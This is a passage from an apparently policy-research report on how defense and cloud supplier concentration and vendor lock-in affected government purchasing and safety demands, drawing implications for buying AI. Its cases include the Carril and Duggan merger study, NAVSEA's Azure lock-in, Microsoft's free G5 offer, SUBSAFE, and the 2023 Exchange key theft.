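Long gaps between purchases can also reduce the number of suppliers. A major weapons program takes years to go from first requirement to full production, and few new ones start. A company that loses a competition, even a fair one, may leave the market because it can't afford to keep its designers and factory until the next one.

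The winner may then control the information a rival would need to maintain or upgrade the product. A contractor that develops a component with its own money can usually keep the technical data for that component restricted, even when the government paid for most of the system. The department calls the result "Swiss cheese" data rights, because the data package it can show other bidders has holes. Its report recommends negotiating for these rights while several firms are still competing for the first contract. This matches the prediction from bargaining theory that a term left out of the first contract becomes more expensive later.

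Mullins puts most weight on the government's own loss of expertise. The defense acquisition workforce shrank by half between 1989 and 1999, just as the department came to depend on fewer, larger firms. The government had also been contracting out work its employees used to do. In 1982, Fort Eustis, an army base in Virginia, invited bids for services such as food, laundry and maintenance. A Northrop subsidiary won by bidding $13.9 million less than the estimated cost of using government employees. But the government had agreed to reimburse the company's costs, and it ended up paying $600,000 more than its own employees would have cost. By then, the base had lost those employees, so it couldn't compete for the next contract by offering to do the work itself.

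Only part of this history applies to AI. Unlike a submarine builder, a frontier developer that loses a government competition can survive on commercial customers. But compliance costs, restricted technical information and officials who cannot judge what they are buying are problems in AI purchasing too. The history therefore gives more reason to expect government buying to keep new AI suppliers out than to make the existing ones merge.

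### Measuring the effect of the mergers

*The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement* (Carril and Duggan, 2020) estimates how the mergers affected defense contracts. It uses records of 4.3 million contract actions (new awards and changes to existing ones) from fiscal years 1985 to 2001, covering every unclassified prime contract of at least $25,000. Between 1990 and 2000, the five largest contractors increased their share of contract dollars from 21.7 to 31.3 percent.

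Simply comparing markets that have many suppliers with markets that have few would be misleading. A firm that develops a clearly better product may win a larger market share and also receive contracts without competition. The market would then be more concentrated and less competitive, but the concentration would not have caused the lack of competition.

Carril and Duggan avoid this problem by using the fact that a merger affects some products much more than others. Before they merged, Martin Marietta had 20.68 percent of the contract dollars for weapons such as guns, and Lockheed had 0.02 percent. A merger should raise the HHI by twice the product of the two firms' shares, which in this case is less than 1 point. In guided missiles, the shares were 4.86 and 21.62 percent, so the predicted rise was 210 points. In the following year, the HHI rose by about 60 points in weapons and 400 points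 in guided missiles.

They calculate such predictions for the four approved mergers in 97 product markets. They then estimate the equation

*Y*ᵢₜ = *α*ᵢ + *λ*ₜ + *β* × HHIᵢₜ + *ε*ᵢₜ

where *Y*ᵢₜ is an outcome in market *i* and year *t*, such as the share of dollars awarded without competition. The term *α*ᵢ captures lasting differences between markets, *λ*ₜ captures changes that affect all markets in a given year, and *ε*ᵢₜ is everything else. The effect of concentration is *β*. To estimate it, Carril and Duggan use only the changes in the HHI that the firms' market shares before the mergers predict. This technique, called instrumental variables, leaves out changes that occurred because one firm improved its product or a new rival arrived.

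The paper measures the index from 0 to 1, so a merger of two firms with 10 percent of the market each raises it by 0.02, or 200 points on the usual scale. For the share of dollars awarded without competition or after a single bid, *β* is 3.41. The merger would raise that share by 0.02 × 3.41, or 6.8 percentage points, from an average of 42 percent. The standard error implies a range of roughly 2 to 12 points.

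The merger would also move 5.1 percent of dollars from fixed-price to cost-plus contracts, which reimburse the contractor's costs and add a fee. On average, about 15 percent of dollars were in cost-plus contracts, so this is an increase of about a third. This result is less certain than the one for competition, because it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance when Carril and Duggan allow goods, services and research to follow separate trends over time.

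The failed merger between Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman helps test whether companies merge in markets where they already expect competition to decline. If they do, competition should have declined in the markets this merger would have affected, even though it never happened. Carril and Duggan find no such decline. They also test randomly generated mergers between large contractors. Only 4 percent of these produce a result for competition as strong as the real one, and 7.6 percent do so for contract type.

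### Whether the government paid more

Carril and Duggan find no significant rise in costs, but each of their three tests has a weakness.

Total spending fell in the markets where concentration rose, but the records don't show how many items the government bought. The Pentagon could have paid lower prices or bought less, such as fewer missiles.

The second test covers what happened after the award, because renegotiating a contract costs money. In more concentrated markets, agencies changed contracts less often and possibly terminated fewer of them. This could mean that the contracts went well, or that agencies put up with poor work because they had no other supplier.

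The third test covers 194 major weapons programs, of which 118 belonged to contractors that merged. After a merger, the estimated total cost of a program was 1 to 2 percent higher relative to the other programs, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 9 percent to a rise of about 13 percent, so the test can't rule out an increase large enough to matter to taxpayers. The programs existed before the mergers, so their contractors had already agreed some of the prices when there were more competitors, and any effect on later programs would not appear. If the mergers also let other firms raise their prices, the comparison would not show that.

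The finding is therefore best read as ruling out a very large increase in the cost of existing programs. The Department of Defense's review of the research similarly found no strong correlation between consolidation and higher program prices.

### The buyer-power explanation

Carril and Duggan think the government's buyer power probably kept prices down. The government was the main customer in many of these markets, and the only one in some. It provided about 70 percent of Lockheed Martin's revenue. A contractor that overcharged on one program would also risk losing future ones.

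The data are consistent with this explanation but are not a test of it. The mergers may instead have made the companies more efficient, with the savings offsetting higher profit margins. Carril and Duggan acknowledge this and call for more research.

An explanation based on buyer power also has to fit the studies of pharmaceuticals and hospital services that Snyder reviewed, in which large buyers got no discounts from monopoly suppliers. One difference is that a maker of guided missiles, unlike a drug company, often cannot sell to other customers, so it has a poor outside option in bargaining even if it has no competitors.

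The authorities also chose which mergers to allow. They stopped the one between Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, which might have done the most damage. The results therefore come from mergers that the government, as the buyer, accepted, and unrestricted consolidation could have had worse effects. The government still used this power in 2022, when Lockheed Martin abandoned its purchase of Aerojet Rocketdyne after the FTC sued.

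Another possible explanation is that the Pentagon knew a great deal about its suppliers' costs. Large defense contractors often had to provide certified cost and pricing data, which made it harder to hide excessive margins. Reforms in the 1990s exempted commercial products from this requirement. Commercial items have made up more than 88 percent of the department's new awards since 2011, compared with 30 to 50 percent in the early 2000s. If cost data helped restrain prices, the government has lost some of that protection since the period Carril and Duggan studied.

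These explanations lead to different expectations for AI. If prices stayed low because contractors depended on the Pentagon, the result should not carry over to a developer that earns most of its revenue elsewhere. It also should not carry over if cost data kept prices low, because a chatbot subscription is a commercial product. If the savings came from efficiency, similar savings in AI would depend on whether the merging companies had duplicate facilities to close.

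### What the contract records leave out

Less competition can also reduce quality, which Carril and Duggan could not observe. They note that a contractor facing less competition might keep its price the same but cut back on field testing, an example directly relevant to safety. The government would then get a worse product, but the cost data would show no harm. Hart and colleagues predicted this kind of hidden cost cutting.

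The paper doesn't measure innovation either. A merger that ends a rivalry between two design teams may leave the military with worse aircraft even if it has no effect on prices for years. Carril and Duggan also raise the possibility that a few giant firms could gain too much influence over the officials who regulate them, which would not appear in contract records.

The shift to cost-plus contracts moves the risk of overruns from the contractor to the government, and federal officials regard such contracts as prone to waste. But they are easier to adapt than fixed-price contracts when something unexpected happens. If a new hazard requires more testing, a contractor that will be reimbursed has less reason to resist than one that must pay for the tests itself. Concentration could therefore make a safety demand more expensive without making it harder to impose, as in the worked bargaining example.

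The data end in 2001, less than four years after the last of the four mergers took effect. The top five firms' share of contract dollars later rose again, from 23.8 percent in 2010 to 30.2 percent in 2016, and the number of surface shipbuilders fell from five to two between 1998 and 2020. The Department of Defense found that 50.1 percent of its contract dollars in fiscal year 2020 went to contracts with at least two bidders, the lowest share in a decade. For major weapons and equipment, the share has historically been only 15 to 40 percent. These figures show that competition remained limited, but they don't measure the effect of later mergers.

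### Concentration and failed contracts

In a more recent study for CSIS, Hunter, Sanders and Huitink analyzed 249,855 defense contracts and task orders from the decade after 2007. They asked whether agencies were more likely to terminate contracts, or to raise them above their original cost ceilings, in concentrated industries. Fewer than 5 percent of the contracts had either problem.

The results depend on how narrowly an industry is defined. The study measures concentration in 79 broad subsectors, such as transportation equipment, and 886 detailed industries, such as guided missiles. A large increase in subsector concentration (two standard deviations of the logarithm of the HHI) was associated with 28 percent higher odds of termination, with a margin of error from 8 to 53 percent. In detailed industries, the odds were 14 percent lower, although this could be due to chance. The study's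 executive summary mistakenly reports fewer terminations as subsector concentration rises, but its results table and the abstract that Hunter and colleagues published on the CSIS website both report more.

The odds of a contract exceeding its cost ceiling were 31 percent lower in concentrated subsectors but 22 percent higher in concentrated detailed industries. Hunter and colleagues suggest that large firms may benefit from economies of scale, while a lack of close rivals weakens their incentive to control costs. A 2020 journal version of the study, *What does consolidation mean for performance?*, found no link between concentration and how often contracts exceeded their ceilings, but the overruns that did occur were larger in more concentrated industries.

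Most surprisingly, the odds of termination were more than twice as high for contracts that attracted five or more offers as for those awarded without competition. Companies facing many rivals may promise too much to win, and protests by losing bidders cause some terminations. Hunter and colleagues also suggest that an agency may hesitate to terminate a contract when no other supplier is available.

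If agencies rarely terminate contracts when they have no alternative supplier, a low termination rate could be a sign of dependence, which matters for enforcing safety terms. The data can't settle this because they don't show which terminations followed a supplier's failure and which happened because the agency changed its plans.

The CSIS study also cannot separate cause from effect as well as Carril and Duggan do. It controls for contract size, length and type but has no equivalent of the merger predictions or the failed merger. In its model, differences between agencies and their contracting offices account for 31 percent of the variation in cost overruns, while differences between industries account for less than 10 percent. Who manages a contract may therefore matter more than how many firms could have won it, which supports Mullins's emphasis on the government's expertise.

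### Firms that leave the market

The number of smaller defense suppliers has also fallen. In *The "Shrinking" Defense Industrial Base*, Hyatt and Everhart (2024) counted 67,768 prime contractors in fiscal year 2015 and 48,476 in 2022. Budget cuts are an unlikely cause, because the Defense Department's contract spending grew over these years.

Mergers do not explain the decline either, because there are far too few of them to account for a net loss of more than 2,700 contractors a year. More than 11,000 firms a year stopped appearing in the contract records, and the thousands of others that appeared for the first time or returned were too few to replace them.

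Hyatt and Everhart sent a survey to about 45,000 firms that seemed to have left, asking why. Of the 1,037 that responded, 679 confirmed that they had left and gave a reason. About a third of this group blamed something about working with the Department of Defense. Nearly a fifth were still bidding but had not won anything recently, so they remained potential suppliers. Hyatt and Everhart estimate that the usual method of counting exits inflates the number by about 50 percent.

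The response rate was only about 1 percent, and firms with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. The proportion that blamed the department is therefore uncertain. The same problem of hidden suppliers affects longer-term figures. McGinn, Kojac and colleagues (2025), in *Government Contracting Trends and Performance Index*, report a fall of over 50 percent in defense prime contractors since 2009. But many of the missing firms still bid or work as subcontractors, according to Smithers' *Is the Number of Contractors in the Defense Industrial Base Decreasing?*

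Three-quarters of the firms in the survey had less than $5 million in annual revenue and fewer than 50 employees. Firms that small could not have replaced Lockheed Martin on a fighter program, but losing them leaves the government with fewer bidders for simpler work and the large contractors with fewer subcontractors to choose from. It also means that fewer companies gain the experience they would need to challenge a large contractor later. Stopping mergers would not bring these firms back, but the one-third that blamed the department might return if the department became easier to work with.

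## How governments became dependent on software and cloud suppliers

An agency that wants to replace its software or cloud provider usually has several companies to choose from, unlike a navy looking for a new submarine builder. Switching is still difficult because the agency has to move data and retrain staff, and may also have to rebuild connected systems, pay more to run its existing software on a rival's cloud, and wait for a new security authorization.

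### Data and connected systems

Some suppliers make customers pay to leave. GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2024) describes a contractor that moved an agency's data into a company's cloud, then required the agency to pay to regain ownership of the data when the contract ended. In another case, an agency had bought hardware for a private cloud nearly a decade earlier from a manufacturer that did not allow other companies' software on it. The agency was adding commercial clouds by July 2024, but its private cloud still depended on the original vendor.

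A supplier can lock in a customer without any such terms. Several agencies had contracts that did not prevent them from leaving certain large cloud providers, but officials told GAO that the agencies could not afford to leave because they had configured their software for those providers.

The Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which builds and maintains the Navy's ships, ran into this problem in 2025. Washington Technology's *Navy awards Microsoft sole-source cloud contract, admits vendor lock-in risk* (2025) traces the problem to 2021, when a small business called G2OPs won a competition to provide NAVSEA's cloud services on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The command's systems came to rely on Azure's own tools for databases, encryption keys and monitoring.

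Negotiations over the final year of that contract ran into trouble. In April 2025, NAVSEA asked Google, Amazon and Oracle, the other companies on the Pentagon's shared cloud contract, whether they could take over. They said they could not support the whole system as configured, or could not do so in time. NAVSEA then gave Microsoft a three-year contract without competition. It wrote that with any other provider it would have to "re-engineer the solution from the ground up".

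Four companies held the Pentagon's cloud contract, but only one could run this system. The 2021 competition selected a firm to provide the service but left the service tied to one cloud. NAVSEA now plans to package its applications in containers, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run, and to use open standards instead of Microsoft's own. If it had required both in 2021, its later search for another provider might have gone better.

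The problem affected only one command's systems, not the whole Navy. The Navy awarded competitive cloud orders to Google and Oracle in December 2025 (Gamboa and Nguyen, *Department of the Navy Awards Cloud Computing Task Orders*, 2025).

Military AI can create a similar dependence. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) gives the example of the Maven Smart System, which the US military uses to select targets. Taxpayers funded its development, but the data company Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military. The platform combines military data with models from several AI companies. The military could therefore have a choice of models and still depend on Palantir for the system that connects them to military data.

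### License terms that penalize rival clouds

Some software companies also run clouds, which gives them a reason to make their software expensive to use on other companies' clouds. GAO asked six randomly selected agencies about licensing restrictions of this kind, and five had encountered them. Four reported or expected higher costs, and three said the restrictions had limited their choice of cloud.

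| Practice | Agencies affected |
|---|---|
| The agency had to buy the same licenses again to use them in the cloud | 3 |
| The vendor required or encouraged the agency to use the vendor's own cloud | 3 |
| The vendor charged extra for running its software on another company's cloud | 2 |
| The vendor charged a fee to convert an existing license for cloud use | 1 |

The extra charge for using a rival's cloud strengthens the vendor's bargaining position in two ways. In the bargaining example, suppose the agency also needs software from A, and A charges 10 to run it on B's cloud. The charge lowers the agency's outside option from 70 to 60. It also means A would receive 10 even if it lost the cloud contract, so A has less reason to offer a low price. A's price for the cloud contract rises from 25 to 35, so the agency pays the full amount of the charge even though it never uses B.

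None of the agencies could tell GAO how much more they had paid. Officials said they had met few restrictions and did not consider them a significant problem. They may be right, but no agency had fully assigned responsibility for identifying and managing these restrictions. GAO's sample is also too small to represent the whole government, so the total cost remains unknown.

Some agencies found ways around the restrictions. Two bought licenses from other sellers, and one negotiated other contract terms that offset the cost of buying its licenses again. Another kept a system in its own data center. All five affected agencies had contracts with more than one cloud provider.

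### Microsoft's free security upgrades

The closest precedent for today's nearly free AI products is Microsoft's 2021 offer to federal agencies. Russian hackers had recently exploited a flaw in a Microsoft product to steal government documents, and the White House asked technology companies to help improve federal security. Microsoft pledged $150 million in technical services. It also let agencies use its more expensive security tools for free for up to a year, according to a November 2024 investigation by ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization.

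Many federal employees had a Microsoft license called the G3. Microsoft's advanced security tools came with the G5, which retailed for nearly 60 percent more. Microsoft had tried for years to sell the upgrade, but many agencies already had similar tools from other companies.

The White House wanted Microsoft to include the tools in the government's existing licenses and turn on the most secure settings by default. An executive told ProPublica that Microsoft would not consider giving the tools away permanently, so it offered them free for a limited time. The government got the safety property it asked for but had to pay to keep it. This matches the worked example's result for a supplier that has a strong position and can adjust its price.

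Earlier that year, Microsoft had offered a free trial of a tool for investigating attacks, but fewer agencies used it than the company had hoped. This time, it also sent consultants into the agencies to install the products and train employees. Former salespeople said the aim was to make the tools part of employees' daily work, so that agencies would be unlikely to remove them when the free period ended. Three said a vice president had asked for forecasts of which customers would go on to pay.

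Salespeople also advised agencies to save money by dropping competing products, since the G5 already included similar tools. Karan Sondhi, a former Microsoft salesperson, said one upgrade could replace six or more suppliers. Two security companies, Trellix and Proofpoint, said they lost federal business as a result. Some competitors were still going through the security authorization process, and several said few contracts remained for them to win.

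According to the former salespeople, every Defense Department customer that accepted the offer, including all the military services, began paying for the G5 when its agreement came up for renewal in 2022 or 2023. Many civilian agencies upgraded too. At retail prices, an agency that had been paying 100 for the G3 would save almost 60 during a free year, then pay almost 180 more over the next three years. Discounts or canceling other security products would reduce the extra cost.

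Microsoft said its only aim was to meet an urgent government request for better security. It said that agencies had no obligation to buy and were free to use other suppliers, and that customers kept the tools because they worked well. The Defense Department said it had tested products from several vendors but declined to say which ones.

The renewals alone do not show who is right, because satisfied and locked-in customers both renew. The former employees' account of the strategy is evidence that Microsoft expected lock-in, but most of them spoke anonymously, and Sondhi now works for Trellix. Better evidence would be whether agencies seriously considered other suppliers at renewal. ProPublica later reported on a 2024 document from the Pentagon's IT agency that described an "exception to fair opportunity", which lets an agency place an order without inviting other contract holders to compete.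 A source from the original investigation cited it as an example of how rivals remained shut out.

The offer also raised legal questions. Federal rules generally forbid officials to accept anything of value from a company seeking government business. Agencies may accept free services if both sides agree in writing that the donor will not be paid, and Microsoft said it had such agreements for its consultants. It treated the software as a 100 percent discount on existing contracts. James Nagle, a lawyer and former Army contracting official, argued that the free software could be an illegal gift, although he knew of no case that had applied the rule this way.

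Christopher Sagers, a professor of antitrust law, told ProPublica that Microsoft might also have illegally excluded competitors by entrenching its product before they could bid. Microsoft said it had designed the offer to avoid antitrust problems and had discussed it informally with Tim Wu, a White House adviser. Wu said he had made clear that the White House could not approve the offer. By December 2024, the FTC was investigating Microsoft's bundling (Android Authority, *Microsoft faces FTC investigation for reeling in federal contracts with freebies*, 2024).

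### The cost of a new security authorization

When an agency wants to switch to a cloud product that has no FedRAMP authorization, the agency, the supplier or both must pay to get it authorized. GAO's *Cloud Security* gives cost estimates for 2020 to 2022. Agencies that sponsored a product spent between $12,000 and $706,000 on each authorization, with the Department of Veterans Affairs averaging about $380,000. Eight suppliers reported costs of $300,000 to $3.7 million.

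These figures are rough because the companies counted different things. One reported $367,000, which covered only the outside firm that assessed its security. A small business reported $3 million, including staff, contractors and changes to its systems. Several suppliers had to redesign parts of their commercial products for the government.

Even the highest figure is small for a frontier developer, but it could deter a startup with no government revenue. Finding an agency to act as sponsor may be harder than finding the money. Four suppliers told GAO that they had difficulty finding a sponsor, and some agencies wanted to use a product but were unwilling to do the work of sponsoring it. The requirement therefore does more to protect established suppliers from small challengers than to protect the largest developers from one another.

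FedRAMP has since tried to lower this barrier with a process called 20x, which replaces much of the written documentation with measurable evidence of security. Participants in its first pilot did not need an agency sponsor. According to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*, waiving this requirement allowed a number of new products to take part, most often software for managing risk and compliance.

The reforms have probably saved time. GSA, which runs FedRAMP, estimated in August 2025 that an authorization took about five weeks, down from an average of more than a year in 2024 (Nextgov, *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year*, 2025). By July 2025, FedRAMP had completed 114 authorizations that fiscal year, more than twice the previous year's total (GSA, 2025). The 20x pilot had produced only four by then, so most of the increase came through the older process.

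The new process opened to cloud providers generally in June 2026. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reports that Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, was the first company to obtain a full certification at the middle level. ChatGPT already had a pilot certification at that level, and Google's Gemini had one at a lower level. Nearly 100 more products were in progress, including some from Anthropic. Smaller companies, such as the legal software firm Filevine, also benefited early by obtaining pilot certifications.

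It is harder to establish whether authorization has also become cheaper, because FedRAMP does not know what suppliers pay their assessors. In January 2026, it proposed requiring both suppliers and assessors to report this. Companies objected that these payments were part of private commercial agreements, and some commenters warned that firms might report false figures, which FedRAMP acknowledged. In February, FedRAMP (2026) said it would not collect pricing information for cloud services or assessors.

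A faster process can also be less rigorous. FedRAMP says it operates with "an absolute minimum of support staff", and former employees told ProPublica that it had become little more than a rubber stamp. GSA replied that its oversight was stronger than before. Limited staff can also favor large suppliers. FedRAMP approved one Microsoft cloud product despite serious doubts about its security, partly because it lacked the resources to continue a review that had already lasted five years, longer than a startup could have sustained.

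### Why federal IT contracts attract few bids

Lock-in is one reason an agency might receive a single bid, but an agency may also stop looking because more bids would save it little. In *Winning by Default*, Kang and Miller (2021) tested the second explanation on 6,981 federal contracts for information technology and telecommunications, worth $2.5 billion in total. The contracts began between fiscal years 2004 and 2015 and, on average, attracted 1.6 bids and cost about $364,000.

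In their model, some sellers have low costs and others have high costs, and the agency doesn't know which is which. The agency decides whether to invite competition and how hard to look for bidders, then negotiates. It can offer a choice of two contracts. One has a lower price and little risk for the seller. The other has a higher price, but the final payment depends on how the project turns out, in a way that makes it unattractive to low-cost sellers. A low-cost seller therefore chooses the first, and the agency gets a good price even without a rival bid.

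Kang and Miller estimate that 94 percent of sellers are low-cost, and that a high-cost seller's costs are $40,910 higher on average. If π is the share of low-cost sellers, the chance that at least one of *n* bidders is low-cost is

1 − (1 − π)ⁿ

This is 94 percent with one bidder and 99.6 percent with two. If we use these averages and ignore the seller's profit, a second bid saves the agency about $2,300, and a third saves only about $140 more. Attracting another bidder costs an estimated $1,700, so the agency has little reason to look for a third.

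Kang and Miller also estimate what would happen if agencies had to invite competition and search hard enough to expect at least two bids. Payments would fall by $950 per contract, less than 0.3 percent, but the agency would spend about $1,390 more on finding bidders and running the competition. Replacing negotiation with sealed bids would raise the average number of bids to 4.3 but save almost nothing. They find little sign that agencies avoid competition because of corruption or paperwork.

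These results are good evidence against treating every single-bid contract as a failure, but they apply to small purchases, with an initial price of at least $150,000, a maximum value below $1 million, and an original term of no more than 400 days. The estimates also rely on treating fixed-price contracts as a sign of a low-cost seller, and the estimated cost difference is imprecise.

The study is less informative about dependence that builds up over several contracts, because it measures how much an agency gains from inviting one more existing seller, not how much it loses when no other seller can do the work. In a wider sample, agencies cited patents, copyrights or a particular brand for 64 percent of the contracts they chose not to open to competition. In many of these cases, an earlier decision to adopt a product may have ruled out other suppliers. Kang and Miller also compare payments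 and costs, so a product with weaker security would look like as good a deal as a more secure one at the same price.

### Cloud and AI suppliers in the United Kingdom

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in July 2025 that competition in cloud services was not working well. Amazon and Microsoft each had roughly 30 to 40 percent of the market, and their shares alone put the HHI at 1,800 or more. Fewer than 1 percent of customers changed provider each year. The authority blamed technical barriers and the fees for moving data, and found that Microsoft's licensing made it harder for Amazon and Google to compete. These findings cover both private and public customers, so government purchasing alone does not explain the lock-in.

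Local governments have less bargaining power than a national ministry. For *Fault Lines* (2026), Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues interviewed 17 people who worked on AI in the British public sector, including policymakers and council staff. One said that councils depend on very few specialist software companies, which want to add their own AI to existing products and charge for it. Another described councils as "at the mercy of vendors", because suppliers do not always act promptly on requests for changes. Suppliers could also be slow to act when a council asks for a safety feature that other customers have not requested.

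Lyu and colleagues also cite a figure of more than £1 billion for Microsoft's public contracts since 2018, nearly three times the total for Palantir, the second-largest supplier. The interviews are better evidence of how dependence feels to officials than of how common it is, because the sample was small and the researchers found participants partly through their own contacts.

Dependence can also begin before a council buys anything. Several participants said that staff were already using ChatGPT secretly or unsafely, sometimes entering confidential case notes. If the council later invites companies to compete for a contract, its employees may already be used to one company's product. In the meantime, the council has no contract through which to set safety requirements.

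## Safety and security demands on suppliers the state could not replace

Three cases directly test whether a state can demand safety from a supplier it depends on. The US Navy can buy nuclear submarines from only two companies, General Dynamics Electric Boat and Newport News Shipbuilding, yet it holds both to a strict safety program. Federal agencies have more cloud providers to choose from, but they struggled for years to get security information from Microsoft. The government owns its F-35 fighters but lacks some of the technical data it would need to maintain them without the contractor.

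### Submarine safety after the loss of the Thresher

On April 10, 1963, the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive with 129 people aboard. In 2003, the admiral in charge of the Navy's technical requirements for submarine safety described the likely causes to Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003). At least one pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room. Saltwater short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew tried to blow the water out of the ballast tanks, but ice had probably formed in the pipes.

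Thresher had about 3,000 brazed joints exposed to full water pressure. During its last stay in a shipyard, workers tested 145 of them with ultrasound, on the understanding that the tests must not delay the vessel. Fourteen percent were substandard, which implies more than 400 weak joints in the whole submarine. The Navy owned the yard, so a private supplier's bargaining power does not explain why the submarine went back to sea despite these results.

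The Navy immediately limited how deep all its submarines could dive. Less than two months later, it created the Submarine Safety Program (SUBSAFE). The program covers only the parts that keep water out or let a submarine recover from flooding. Other programs deal with fire, weapons and the reactor.

To certify a new submarine, the Navy and the shipyard go through these steps:

1. The Navy writes the SUBSAFE requirements into the design and construction contract.
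2. Workers sign a record of each relevant job, such as a weld or a pressure test. The records are kept for the life of the submarine.
3. A Navy office assigned to the contractor monitors the work. The contractor and this office both state formally that the work complies.
4. Auditors examine a sample of the records and the installed equipment.
5. A senior official reviews the evidence and decides whether the submarine may begin sea trials. A second review follows before it can operate without restrictions.

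A missing record blocks certification, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done", as Sullivan puts it. This rule addresses a problem Hart and colleagues identified, that contractors can save money in ways the buyer can't see. A yard that skips a test has to forge a signed record, which is riskier than quietly doing less. The contractors' designers and senior managers also often go on the sea trials, so they share the danger if the work is bad.

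Three separate groups within the Navy take part in the final certification decision: the managers responsible for cost and schedule, the engineers who set the technical standards, and the safety office. Each can stop certification until the others resolve its concern. The Navy also audits the policies and working practices of every organization that does SUBSAFE work, including its own headquarters.

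Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. Since then it has lost one, USS Scorpion in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. Orzalli, a former chairman of the program's oversight committee, reports that the Navy lost no certified submarine in the program's first 50 years. The comparison somewhat overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because the earlier period includes the primitive submarines of the First World War, and better designs would have reduced losses anyway. SUBSAFE also can't explain why the Navy avoided accidents outside the program's scope.

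### Enforcing the rules with two shipyards

SUBSAFE began when the Navy had more submarine builders, and it continued after their number fell to two. Those two, Electric Boat and Newport News, now build Virginia-class submarines together. The Navy therefore can't easily punish one yard by giving the next submarine to the other, but it can refuse to certify the current one.

The yards have good reasons to cooperate. They cannot sell nuclear submarines to anyone else without the government's permission, and they can include the cost of compliance in the price because the requirements are in the contract from the start. The worked bargaining example predicts that a buyer in this situation gets its safety term even from a monopolist.

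The SUBSAFE program's worst period had more to do with complacency than with the number of shipyards. In the mid-1980s, audits and a series of component failures raised doubts about the quality of the program's work. A senior review group found that past success had made people complacent and that they had begun to treat standards as goals. The Navy had already set up an independent safety and quality office in 1985, and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 made the review more urgent.

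Staffing was another weakness. From 1998, the command responsible for ships hired more than 1,000 engineers, but so many left that it gained only 300. Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that he remained worried about the command's ability to oversee submarine construction and maintenance. Staff cuts weaken a safety program that depends on inspectors, even if every contractor stays in business.

### The theft of a Microsoft signing key

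In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government broke into email accounts at 22 organizations through Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. The group also broke into about 500 personal accounts. The victims included the commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), written by a panel of federal officials and private experts, reports that the intruders got in with a stolen signing key. Cloud providers use such keys to prove that a login is genuine. Microsoft had created this one in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. But that year it stopped replacing such keys after the manual process contributed to a major outage, and it had no automated process ready for its consumer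 systems. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it open government mailboxes too.

The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. It had paid for the G5 license, the upgrade in Microsoft's 2021 free offer. The license included a log of access to individual mailboxes, and the department's analysts had built their own alerts from that log. The Commerce Department did not have the license and learned of the break-in from Microsoft a week later. Microsoft then turned on the extra logging but could not supply the earlier logs because it had never collected them. British victims had the same problem.

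An agency's ability to check on its supplier therefore depended partly on which of the supplier's products it had bought. An agency that bought the log also had to analyze it, which few organizations did in detail. The State Department's alerts drew on three years of experience with suspicious mailbox activity.

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Part of its evidence came from competitors. Google recorded many of the login credentials it issued, so it could recognize a forgery. Amazon used keys that could authorize only one specific action. Every protection the board recommended was already in use at one or more major cloud companies, so it was hard to argue that the demands were impractical. Even when a state can't switch to a supplier's competitors, it can use them to see what is technically possible,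 a comparison it wouldn't have with a single supplier.

The board relied on voluntary cooperation and could only make recommendations, but its questions had an effect. In September 2023, Microsoft published a probable explanation of how the hackers got the key. It told the board in November that the explanation was inaccurate, but only corrected it publicly in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked when it would. At the end of the review, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

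### Free logs and continued purchases

The intrusion did lead to better security logs for agencies. In July 2023, Microsoft's *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* promised all customers detailed logs of email access and more than 30 other types of log data at no extra cost. Microsoft would also keep the logs for 180 days by default instead of 90. The head of CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, said the decision followed more than a year of joint work. After a six-month trial with a few agencies, CISA announced in February 2024 that the logs were becoming available to all civilian agencies using Microsoft's audit tool.

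The year of discussions before the intrusion suggests that polite requests were not enough. Public embarrassment probably helped, although Microsoft may have been close to agreeing already. The demand was also inexpensive to meet and easy to verify, so even a dominant supplier should accept it. Any customer could see whether the logs were there, and Microsoft could provide them without redesigning its cloud and still charge for longer storage and better analysis.

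Agencies don't seem to have bought less from Microsoft because of the intrusion. TechRadar's *Despite hack and senate complaints, Pentagon says it will continue Microsoft usage* reports that two senators accused the Defense Department of "doubling down" on the company. In September 2025, GSA (2025) announced a government-wide agreement with discounts on Microsoft's office software, cloud and AI assistant, which it said could save $3.1 billion in the first year. Garland (2025) estimates that Microsoft receives about $5 billion a year from the federal government, roughly a quarter of federal spending on commercial software. NetChoice, a technology trade association, supported that paper, which argues against the government's reliance on established vendors. A single annual estimate can't show whether sales would have grown faster without the intrusion.

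Microsoft may have improved its security without losing customers. *Cyber Safety Review Board* (Joyce, 2024), an account by one of the board's members, describes a significant effort by the company to replace outdated technology and strengthen its basic protections. Microsoft had reasons to act besides the threat of losing sales, including public criticism from a government panel and the prospect of new rules.

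### A security review that could not end in refusal

FedRAMP's five-year review of another Microsoft product, Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), shows more clearly how dependence can weaken a safety demand. GCC High holds some of the government's most sensitive unclassified data. In 2020, FedRAMP asked for diagrams showing where data was encrypted as it moved between servers. Former reviewers told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely provided this level of detail. Microsoft supplied a paper about its encryption strategy, then diagrams that the reviewers considered incomplete.

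Microsoft's representative blamed the lack of a standard for drawing the diagrams. The company says it provided comprehensive documentation and found other ways to share the information. People familiar with the technology said instead that Microsoft had built its cloud on decades-old software that even its own engineers had struggled to map. If they are right, this demand was expensive to meet, unlike the demand for free logs.

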